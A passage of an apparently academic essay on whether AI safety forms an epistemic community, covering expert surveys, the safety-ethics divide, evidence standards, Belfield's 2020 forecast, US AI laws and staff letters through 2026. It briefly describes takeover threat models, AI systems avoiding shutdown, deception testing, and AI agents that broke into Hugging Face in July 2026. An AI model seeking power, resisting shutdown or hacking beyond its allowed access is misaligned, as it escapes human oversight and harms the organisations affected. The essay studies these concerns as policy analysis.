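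Experts outside the field disagree more. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad views, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent that they might be unable to control. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Much of the standard account of AI takeover rests on that idea. Because the sample was not limited to safety specialists, the results suggest that the AI safety community has not persuaded the wider discipline, but it could still be an epistemic community.

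The range of opinion among the field's own leaders is harder to dismiss. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent, but the answers ran from 5 to 95 per cent, and the middle half from 14 to 50. This spread doesn't prove that the respondents held different causal beliefs, since two doctors can agree about the cause of a disease and disagree about a patient's prospects. Respondents also differed on whether disempowerment included a future in which AI systems had taken over but preserved human values. Still, people who expect disaster will probably give a government different advice from people who consider it a remote possibility.

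Their views on spending show a clearer division over causes. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent dictatorship. The group leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by an AI system with the wrong goals. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 wanted more work on that danger, and those who expected it later wanted considerably less. The organisers asked about changes to current spending, so a respondent could consider the danger grave and still think that enough people were working on it. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees from a like-minded part of the field. If so, the wider community may disagree more.

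People in AI safety still share a more general causal belief, that humans are building systems whose abilities may exceed human capacity to control the consequences. This belief is enough to justify caution. But Haas expects causal beliefs to help people choose between policies, and this one is too general to support a choice between testing for deception, restricting access and breaking up concentrations of power.

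### The divide between safety and ethics

Other researchers also want to prevent harm from AI, but they start from concerns about discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable companies, and call their field AI ethics. If the two groups form one community, AI safety's claim to shared causal beliefs becomes much weaker. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measure how separate the groups are by studying who writes papers with whom.

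Roytburg and Miller collected more than 102,000 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. A paper's score was the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and an author's score combined the scores of their papers. To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

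Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that take place within a group. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' scores. The percentages imply that, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 between ethics researchers and 17 between the groups.

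The divide is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Researchers are labeled by their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Some homophily would therefore appear even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks that had randomly shuffled labels or links, but shuffling also breaks the connection between co-authorship and labels, so the comparison can't correct for it. Just over half of the researchers they kept had also used keywords from both lists, and the calculation appears to put each of these people on one side or leave them out.

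Contact between the groups seems to depend on a few individuals, but mostly because a few researchers have a great many co-authors. The 1 per cent of authors with the most connections lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the groups, and the figure was still 53 per cent when the labels were random.

Separate networks can still work on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred, and the safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Both sets of papers addressed transparency, reproducible research and inadequate governance. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher might recommend the same independent audit for different reasons. Haas would call them allies rather than one community,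 because they do not share a causal account of the harm.

### Notions of validity

Haas lets an epistemic community set its own standards of evidence, so writing on a forum without peer review doesn't disqualify anyone. But the members must agree on what makes a claim credible.

LessWrong has a system for judging claims. Its moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and users vote posts up or down, with established users' votes counting for more. *From paperclips to bombs* describes the moderation as a filter for rigour. The system could equally filter for conformity, because users gain voting weight by writing things that earlier users liked. Four of McLean's interviewees worried that people in the field deferred too much to a few leading figures.

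Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped the burdens of academia and perhaps lost some of its strengths. A researcher can post an idea on a forum and read objections the next day, but the objections come mostly from people who already accept the same premises. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, although safety researchers do publish at general machine learning conferences, where Roytburg and Miller found their papers.

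The interviews suggest that even insiders don't agree on a standard. Nine of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Turner complained of long chains of reasoning by analogy that nobody had tried to test. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier approach, saying that no highly capable general-purpose models had existed to experiment on, but he thought the best work was all empirical by the time of the interview. McLean could not interview anyone from MIRI, so its staff did not have a chance to answer the criticism.

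A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events can check afterwards whether about seventy of them happened. This works for questions such as whether a model will pass a certain test by December, but not for human extinction, which can't happen repeatedly and would leave nobody to check the forecast. A good record on short-term questions is some reason to trust a person's judgement about catastrophe, but the two tasks may require different skills. Officials who receive a median estimate of 25 per cent should know that it summarises opinions and is not based on a record of successful predictions.

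Experiments on existing models are easier to check, though they are less conclusive than they look. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI researchers have to show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers have to show that it will not do something even under pressure. If a system scores 99.9 per cent, which would be excellent on an ordinary test, a safety researcher still has to ask what happened in the other 0.1 per cent of cases and whether the system behaved well because it recognised the test.

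To find out how researchers meet this burden, Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Four reported worst-case results or results under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

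The measure is also strict, because replications normally come after the paper they replicate and a new paper can rarely cite one of itself. This makes the last result less damning. A better test would follow each paper for several years and count how many other teams checked its findings. Even so, the pilot supports the limited conclusion that alignment researchers admit uncertainty in their papers but have not made independent checking a condition of publishing. Outsiders who rely on the results have to take more on trust than they would in aviation, where regulators require strong evidence that particular failures will be extremely rare.

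AI safety fits Haas's definition least well on shared notions of validity. Some people in the field trust careful arguments about future systems, while others trust only measurements of present ones. The two groups can cooperate for a long time, but they will not recognise the same anomalies, which Haas relies on to tell experts from campaigners.

### The policy enterprise

Members agree more about policy than about evidence, at least when the policy is safety testing. Seven of McLean's interviewees emphasised regulation, most commonly a requirement that new models pass safety tests before release, and two said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. Testing appeals to people with different causal beliefs because an examiner can check a model for both deceptive behaviour and willingness to help with weapons in the same exercise.

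This agreement does not extend to a pause in AI development. Three interviewees wanted to slow development in some way. Ben Cottier doubted that researchers would quickly find a good alignment method and wanted time to try several. Three interviewees thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one was in favour. Belrose argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models and would make progress more abrupt when it ended. Turner would have liked slower progress but regarded the calls for a pause as a panicked response to dangers he did not believe in. His position follows from his causal beliefs, as Haas's theory predicts.

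Members also disagree about AI companies that some of them helped to create. Concern about safety played a part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five interviewees thought the existence of these companies was probably bad for the world. Daniel Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three largest oil companies. By contrast, arms control experts in 1960 could disagree about missile defence without suspecting that a colleague's employer was making the problem worse.

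Governments nevertheless treat these people as experts. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees a sign of the community's political relevance in a policy roadmap from a bipartisan group of American senators, which was mainly about innovation but had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. That section is weak evidence of influence, since the senators could have worried about AI without anyone's help. The government testing institutes are better evidence of recognition, because they hired people from the field.

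### A movement or a coalition

Haas classifies a group whose members share values but not causal beliefs as a social movement or an interest group. Some people in AI safety would accept the label "social movement". Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, told McLean that many in the field had an "elite disruptor mindset" and trusted too much in private deals. She cited the hope that OpenAI and Anthropic would voluntarily build AI safely. She wanted instead to educate the public so that voters would pressure governments, and she proposed presenting the issue as a few companies endangering everyone else.

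Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a related argument in 2026, after an attack that it linked to writings about AI doom. PauseAI condemned the attack. The article suggested that such violence might have been a foreseeable result of a technical community raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. One attack can't establish this, because broad political movements have also had violent followers. The article is more persuasive when it observes that experts told the public AI might kill everyone years before they offered most people anything to do about it.

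The case for mass politics rests partly on already apparent weaknesses of expert persuasion. Companies employ far more lobbyists than safety organisations do, and a new president can dismiss advisers or revoke an order. Politicians of any party have to take notice of large numbers of voters. But Cottier warned McLean that polarisation leads to less action, and an expert who leads a protest may lose the reputation for impartiality on which Haas thinks expert influence depends. The two approaches can coexist, as when climate scientists kept their own standards of evidence while a mass movement used their findings. But the movement's success then has to be explained partly by its numbers, which Haas's theory does not cover.

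The leaders surveyed in February 2026 were already moving towards politics. They ranked advocacy and policy near the top of the kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of the fourteen options.

AI safety may be better described as an advocacy coalition than as a movement. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s and 1990s to explain disputes that last a decade or more. In their account, officials, researchers, campaigners and journalists who share policy beliefs coordinate their actions against a rival coalition. A coalition's beliefs have three layers: a deep core of basic values, a policy core of views about a problem's causes and the general direction of policy, and secondary beliefs about details such as the level at which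 a rule should apply. Members will change their secondary beliefs when evidence requires it, but they defend the policy core and almost never give up the deep core.

The campaign for SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, looked like such a coalition. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, co-sponsored the bill with a youth organisation and a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power. Another supporter was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had a direct interest in limiting AI companies, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

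An even more mixed group backed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The call defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, and the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. Signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Signing a statement takes much less coordination than campaigning for a bill, so the list alone doesn't show that the signatories form a coalition. But the call requires the public's support as well as experts' agreement before the ban is lifted, which is unusual for a group that expects to win by expertise alone.

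The advocacy coalition framework treats a scientist who joins a coalition as one ally among many, so it would not explain why governments hired AI safety researchers to design tests but did not hire protesters. An advocacy coalition can contain an epistemic community, and the one in AI safety probably contains at least the beginnings of one.

### What members do when a belief fails

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by whether members revise their advice, or withdraw from the debate, when evidence undermines their causal beliefs. AI safety has faced a fairly large anomaly of this kind. Many early writers expected advanced AI to be an agent that reasoned its way to intelligence and single-mindedly pursued a specified goal, but the most capable systems of the 2020s learned mainly from enormous quantities of human writing.

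Turner's reaction is the closest to what Haas describes. He had earlier published mathematical results on why agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. By the time of his interview, he rejected the standard account of takeover and opposed the policy many people derived from it. Jamie Bernardi also told McLean that the older theory about goals seemed wrong, but he thought a system might still seek power because it had learned to do so from people.

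Bernardi's argument may be right, since a danger can have more than one cause. But a sceptic would also expect such an argument from a coalition that defends its core beliefs by replacing the reasons for them. To tell these possibilities apart, he would have to predict how a model trained on human writing should behave if the new explanation is correct. If researchers then found no power-seeking under the predicted conditions, a member of an epistemic community should lower their estimate of the danger.

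MIRI changed its advice in the opposite direction. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. It still believed in the danger but had lost confidence in research as the remedy, so it came to recommend a more drastic policy. This was a genuine revision, and a major one for an organisation that had spent two decades on research, but it doesn't show how MIRI would respond to evidence against the danger itself.

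In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI, whether up or down. Few interest groups invite people to refute them. But the fund would have judged entries by whether they changed its mind, and it collapsed two months later. The offer therefore shows that the fund was willing to debate, but gives little evidence of how it would have acted on a strong objection.

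This conduct meets the milder version of Haas's test, because members did revise their ideas. Whether they would withdraw from the policy debate remains unproven. People who stop believing in the danger are likely to stop calling themselves AI safety researchers, so interviews such as McLean's and surveys of the field's leaders would miss them. A proper test would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

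### Where to draw the boundary

AI safety researchers disagree about what the term covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk, because they mostly discuss future catastrophes. But they see no good reason to treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Their argument is about what the field ought to be. Adopting their definition might lead to fairer priorities, but it would also bring together people with so many different causal beliefs that Haas's concept would no longer apply.

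| Who counts as a member | Closest classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tries to reduce harm from AI | Several disciplines and movements | They give priority to different harms and mostly work in separate networks |
| Researchers, funders, advocates and officials concerned with severe risks | Advocacy coalition | They can support the same policy for different reasons |
| Researchers who study loss of control | Partial epistemic community | They share values, but disagree about evidence and a pause |
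| Specialists who test models for dangerous abilities | Epistemic community, or close to one | They share methods and want governments to require testing |

The testing specialists work in companies, non-profits and government institutes. They believe that a model can acquire dangerous abilities before its developers notice, and that testing can reveal those abilities in time for someone to act. Ajeya Cotra told McLean, for example, that tests on a series of models might show a trend towards danger several versions before a dangerous model existed, which would give its developer time to improve security and warn the government.

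AI safety researchers still disagree about what tests can prove. Cotra thought studying a model's behaviour from the outside might provide up to 85 per cent of what was needed. Hubinger thought only interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could rule out deception. Researchers can partly settle this disagreement by training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing which method finds it. People who reject the idea of an AI takeover could accept the result of that experiment, but not an argument about a superintelligence that nobody has built.

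A narrow boundary is risky because anyone can make a group look united by leaving out the people who disagree, or influential by including only those whom governments hired. Haas's documentary method offers some protection, because a researcher can list the people who were writing about tests for dangerous abilities before any government took an interest, and then follow all of them. That list would mostly exclude Yudkowsky and the supporters of a pause, although they did a great deal to make the danger widely known. The specialists who best fit Haas's definition may therefore owe some of their standing to campaigners who fall outside it.

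## When experts succeed, and how a 2020 forecast for AI has fared

Officials can ignore a group that meets every part of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Most studies after the 1992 special issue examined one group at a time, which made it hard to see why some groups persuade governments and others fail. In 2013 Cross proposed comparing groups and treating influence as a matter of degree.

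### Cohesion and professionalism

Cross's main hypothesis is that a more cohesive community is more likely to influence policy. Haas had concentrated on whether members have recognised expertise and agree about what they know, but Cross thinks their relationships and how they persuade one another matter even more. Colleagues who trust each other can settle their differences in private and then give officials a single recommendation, which carries more weight because it looks like the considered view of the people who know the subject best.

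She thinks this cohesion comes mainly from professionalism and suggests four signs of it: demanding selection and training, frequent meetings (preferably informal and face to face), shared professional norms, and a common culture. A group can be weak in one of these and still count as an epistemic community. Its members don't have to be scientists, so she includes some groups of diplomats, generals and religious leaders.

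The senior officers who represent their countries on the European Union's military committee have similar training and overlapping careers. If a government sends one of them firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, the officer will often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read them out. Professional loyalty can evidently compete with loyalty to a government. But this doesn't show that the officers' cohesion gave them their influence, since governments had appointed them and may have accepted their advice for that reason. Cohesion can also result from influence, because officials who value a group's advice tend to fund the group and give it reasons to meet.

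By these measures, the AI safety community is moderately strong. Its members meet often and have a distinctive culture, but they have no standard training and disagree about what counts as good evidence. Cross would also consider how hard their task is, since she counts even a little influence as significant when a policy is highly controversial. That is fair to the experts, but a group's admirers and critics will probably disagree about how hard its task was.

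### Belfield's five factors

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield used five factors from Cross's article to forecast how much influence AI experts would have. He worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was assessing his own community.

Belfield credits the factors to Cross, but they come from a table in which Cross condensed other scholars' findings, and she doubts the importance of one of them. Haas wrote in 2001 that governments will seek and select new ideas "only after crises". Cross replies that uncertainty is almost constant in international politics. She argues that a crisis may lead officials to consult experts more often without making them more likely to follow the advice.

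"Policy field coherence" means that experts do better when they can cite respected numbers and when their goals fit the norms of existing institutions. Cross's table also lists greater success with natural systems, such as the environment, than with social ones. Belfield changed "natural" to "technical", which is defensible because engineers can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but the change makes AI look more similar to environmental problems such as ozone depletion than Cross's wording would.

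| Factor | Belfield's view in 2020 | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Favourable, because AI's effects were new and complex | Novelty would fade, but the issue would stay complex and salient |
| Experts have access to decision makers and understand them | Favourable in companies and governments | Access would continue |
| The field has respected data and compatible norms | Favourable, because researchers could measure bias and errors | Data would improve, except on weapons nobody had yet used |
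| Policy is at an early or technocratic phase | Favourable, because experts had helped set the first terms of debate | Terms would harden and the issue might become more political |
| Experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Mostly favourable | Credibility would last, but cohesion might not |

Belfield applied the factors to the whole "AI community", in which he included researchers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers. One of his cases was the campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. A 2015 open letter against such weapons had gathered signatures from 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. In 2018 fifty people announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that they suspected of weapons research, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not build autonomous weapons. Belfield acknowledged that the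 campaign had not won an international ban, but it had put the subject on the agenda of a United Nations forum.

Many of these people were not part of the AI safety community, so their success is weak evidence of whether governments will act on the risk of losing control of AI. Belfield's overall forecast was also cautious, in that he thought the experts' window of influence might shrink but was unlikely to close. He gave no probability, and no date beyond "the next few years", so almost any outcome short of complete failure would fit the forecast. His separate expectations are easier to check.

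### Letters, laws and pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. That May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Ursula von der Leyen later quoted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one, perhaps because it contained no specific request. The letter and the statement made the issue more prominent but had no legal force.

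In California, experts' proposals became law after an earlier AI bill failed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by companies, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

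Belfield's factors explain this sequence fairly well. Requiring disclosure fits the norms of American business regulation better than requiring companies to be able to shut down a product, and the governor's advisers had credibility that the first bill's sponsors lacked. However, SB 53 also required less of companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom may have signed it because the opposition was weaker, whatever he thought of the advice.

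New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois then enacted SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Illinois requires safety audits, while other state laws focus on transparency plans and incident reports.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. None of the administration's main attempts to override the states was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*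 (2026) points out.

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, create internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review the results. The accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding".

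| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Safety plans, audits and the ability to shut models down |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
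| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Safety audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |

On 3 December administration officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023. Three years of expert advice had therefore made federal pledges more specific but not compulsory, while California had gone further with the same industry.

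### How the expectations have fared

Belfield was right that access would continue, but company representatives have benefited most. On 4 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met at the White House to discuss rules for advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish the resulting framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent the next month, outside groups asked for its release so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

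The "Super Intelligence Force", a group Trump set up in October to coordinate federal policy, gives independent experts little more. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. The people Trump listed for them to consult include consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but not scientists. Some scientists will probably reach the group through companies or public interest organisations, although Belfield had expected a more direct route.

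He was also right that the terms of debate would harden. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold from Biden's revoked order. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, used it too and, like SB 53, combined published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Anyone who thinks the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger now has to argue against a number that several legislatures have already used.

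However, Belfield also expected new technical abilities to keep creating new policy questions, and they have. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the FRONTIER Act by Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's two authors. Her version would add disclosure and audits to cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Legislators have only begun to consider this problem, so experts can still influence how they define it.

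Politicisation has grown, but it hasn't followed party lines consistently. The Utah bill passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the Trump administration told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting senator that June with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A Republican administration had opposed a Republican legislator's bill, so the conflict was as much between the federal government and the states as between parties.

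Belfield's factors imply that politics makes experts less persuasive, because officials start to think about votes instead of technical advice. But voters can also push officials towards what experts recommend. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs. Trahan nevertheless announced two weeks after the election that her revised bill would let states keep stricter laws than the federal one. If it passes, the election will probably have contributed at least as much as the experts did.

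Belfield's expectation about novelty has fared worst. He thought the sense of crisis might fade as people began to make sense of the issues. Instead, chatbots, and later agents that could break into other companies' systems, made AI seem new again and gave officials more reason to seek advice. As he expected, data has improved, at least data on what models can do in tests. Incident reports should add evidence about what models do outside tests, if companies report honestly.

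Belfield left open whether the community was cohesive, and the answer depends on the issue. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing laboratories agreed that governments should prepare ways to slow AI development. Days earlier, other people in the industry had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. The experts' opponents were therefore divided too, which matters because Belfield's factor requires only that a community be more cohesive than its rivals.

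### What staff could demand

In Belfield's second explanation, AI specialists can demand changes at work without persuading anyone, because their employers depend on them. Their bargaining power depends on how much a refusal would harm the employer and how easily the staff could withstand the consequences. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Fear of losing staff or customers would have been enough to make managers give way, even if they rejected the letter's moral argument. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

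Most conditions favoured the staff in 2020. Large technology companies sold services to the public, so they were sensitive to bad publicity. Replacements were also scarce, and specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. A small British survey found that 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But few employees belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly. Belfield also expected universities to train more specialists, which would weaken the staff's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast.

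The clearest later demonstration of this power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees used it to defend their chief executive rather than to advance AI safety. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless it reinstated him. Many of them also owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. Altman was back within days. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the effective altruism movement. Scarce staff can force a company to do what they want, but what they want may not be what a safety expert would advise.

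Belfield had doubted that staff would stay united on military work. After the Maven protest, Google publicly promised not to use AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Anthropic later rejected a Pentagon arrangement that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed a joint letter asking for limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. A union might use the same reasoning, since workers at one company can't hold out for long if a competitor accepts the work.

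Secrecy agreements have also remained a problem. The Hill reported that in June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risks. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 give staff some of what they asked for, which not every employer had granted.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter on slowing AI development, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories thought that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The blogger thezvi, who supported the letter, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls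 For Being Able to Pace* that this distinction allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

The letter doesn't fit Belfield's picture of workers bargaining with managers, because some managers signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Everyone who signed faced the same problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Only a government or an agreement among companies could solve it. Some employees may still have feared their employers. On the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*.

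Two months later, the accord gave the signatories audits and board oversight but no tools for slowing development. An agreement among the companies would carry legal risks. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The letter also suggests that staff influence may not last. Staff have influence because they are scarce, and companies that automate AI research will need fewer of them.

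On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that superintelligence might destroy humanity. The chair of a legal conference writes in The Legal 500's *American Bar Association AI & Robotics National Institute* (2026) that the warning made his planned panel on dangerous AI suddenly topical, and that he changed its contents. One lawyer's account proves little about policy, but it shows how someone can gain public influence by resigning from a company.

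### Accidents or arguments

Many of the government's actions in 2026 followed the July accident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The staff letter appeared about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the accord, the Super Intelligence Force and a new AI safety caucus in the House all came later. Perhaps governments were responding to the accident and would have reacted in much the same way without an AI safety community.

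The theory already allows for such shocks, since Haas expected crises to make officials look for advice. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (Machoň, 2023) combines Cross's account of experts with the idea of "focusing events", such as plane crashes or oil spills, which are sudden, rare and harmful enough to make politicians notice a neglected problem. Machoň studied space debris and argued that experts are more likely to keep a problem on the agenda if they use such an event to explain it. While politicians are paying attention, experts can interpret the event and propose a remedy.

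This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because its supporters can count any action after an accident as a success for experts. It helps to check whether a policy existed before the accident that supposedly caused it. The July accident can't have produced the laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. Nor can it have produced the 269-page draft bill requiring twice-yearly audits of leading AI companies, which two House members, one from each party, released on 4 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

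The administration had also begun to change its position earlier, in June, when Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of new models. Officials can therefore respond to what a model can do before it causes a major accident, but they need someone to test it and tell them the results, and that person may work for the company that built it.

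Crowell & Moring say the breaches helped prompt a wave of state laws, but this can be true only of the later ones, such as the laws California passed in October on approving AI auditors. Legislation was already under way in the states, and the breaches probably made those efforts more urgent and gave officials a public reason for them. Baker Botts report that some federal agencies also increased their pressure after the breaches, and mention the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies.

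The July accident had a clearer effect on the White House's willingness to accept outside audits. In February the administration opposed a state law that would have made companies publish safety plans. In September it asked companies to hire auditors, and the accord includes a promise to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which closely describes the accident. The change was smaller than it looks, because the administration still disliked compulsory rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president still preferred working with companies to regulating them.

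Experts have a stronger claim to have influenced the choice of remedy. An official wouldn't conclude from a break-in alone that a company needs an independent audit of how it monitors its models. Safety researchers had been recommending audits for years, but so had accountants and securities lawyers in other industries, and the accord's board committees resemble ordinary corporate governance. The Super Intelligence Force has also considered holding companies responsible under existing liability laws, a remedy that owes little to AI safety research. In October it told laboratories to report incidents, although it had no statutory power to compel them, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

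The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027. If it recommends tests for dangerous abilities and common thresholds for reporting incidents, researchers could look for who suggested them. If it recommends only lawsuits and enforcing existing law, the accident will have prompted the government to act, but AI safety experts will have had little say in what it did.

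## Why Britain took up AI safety in 2023

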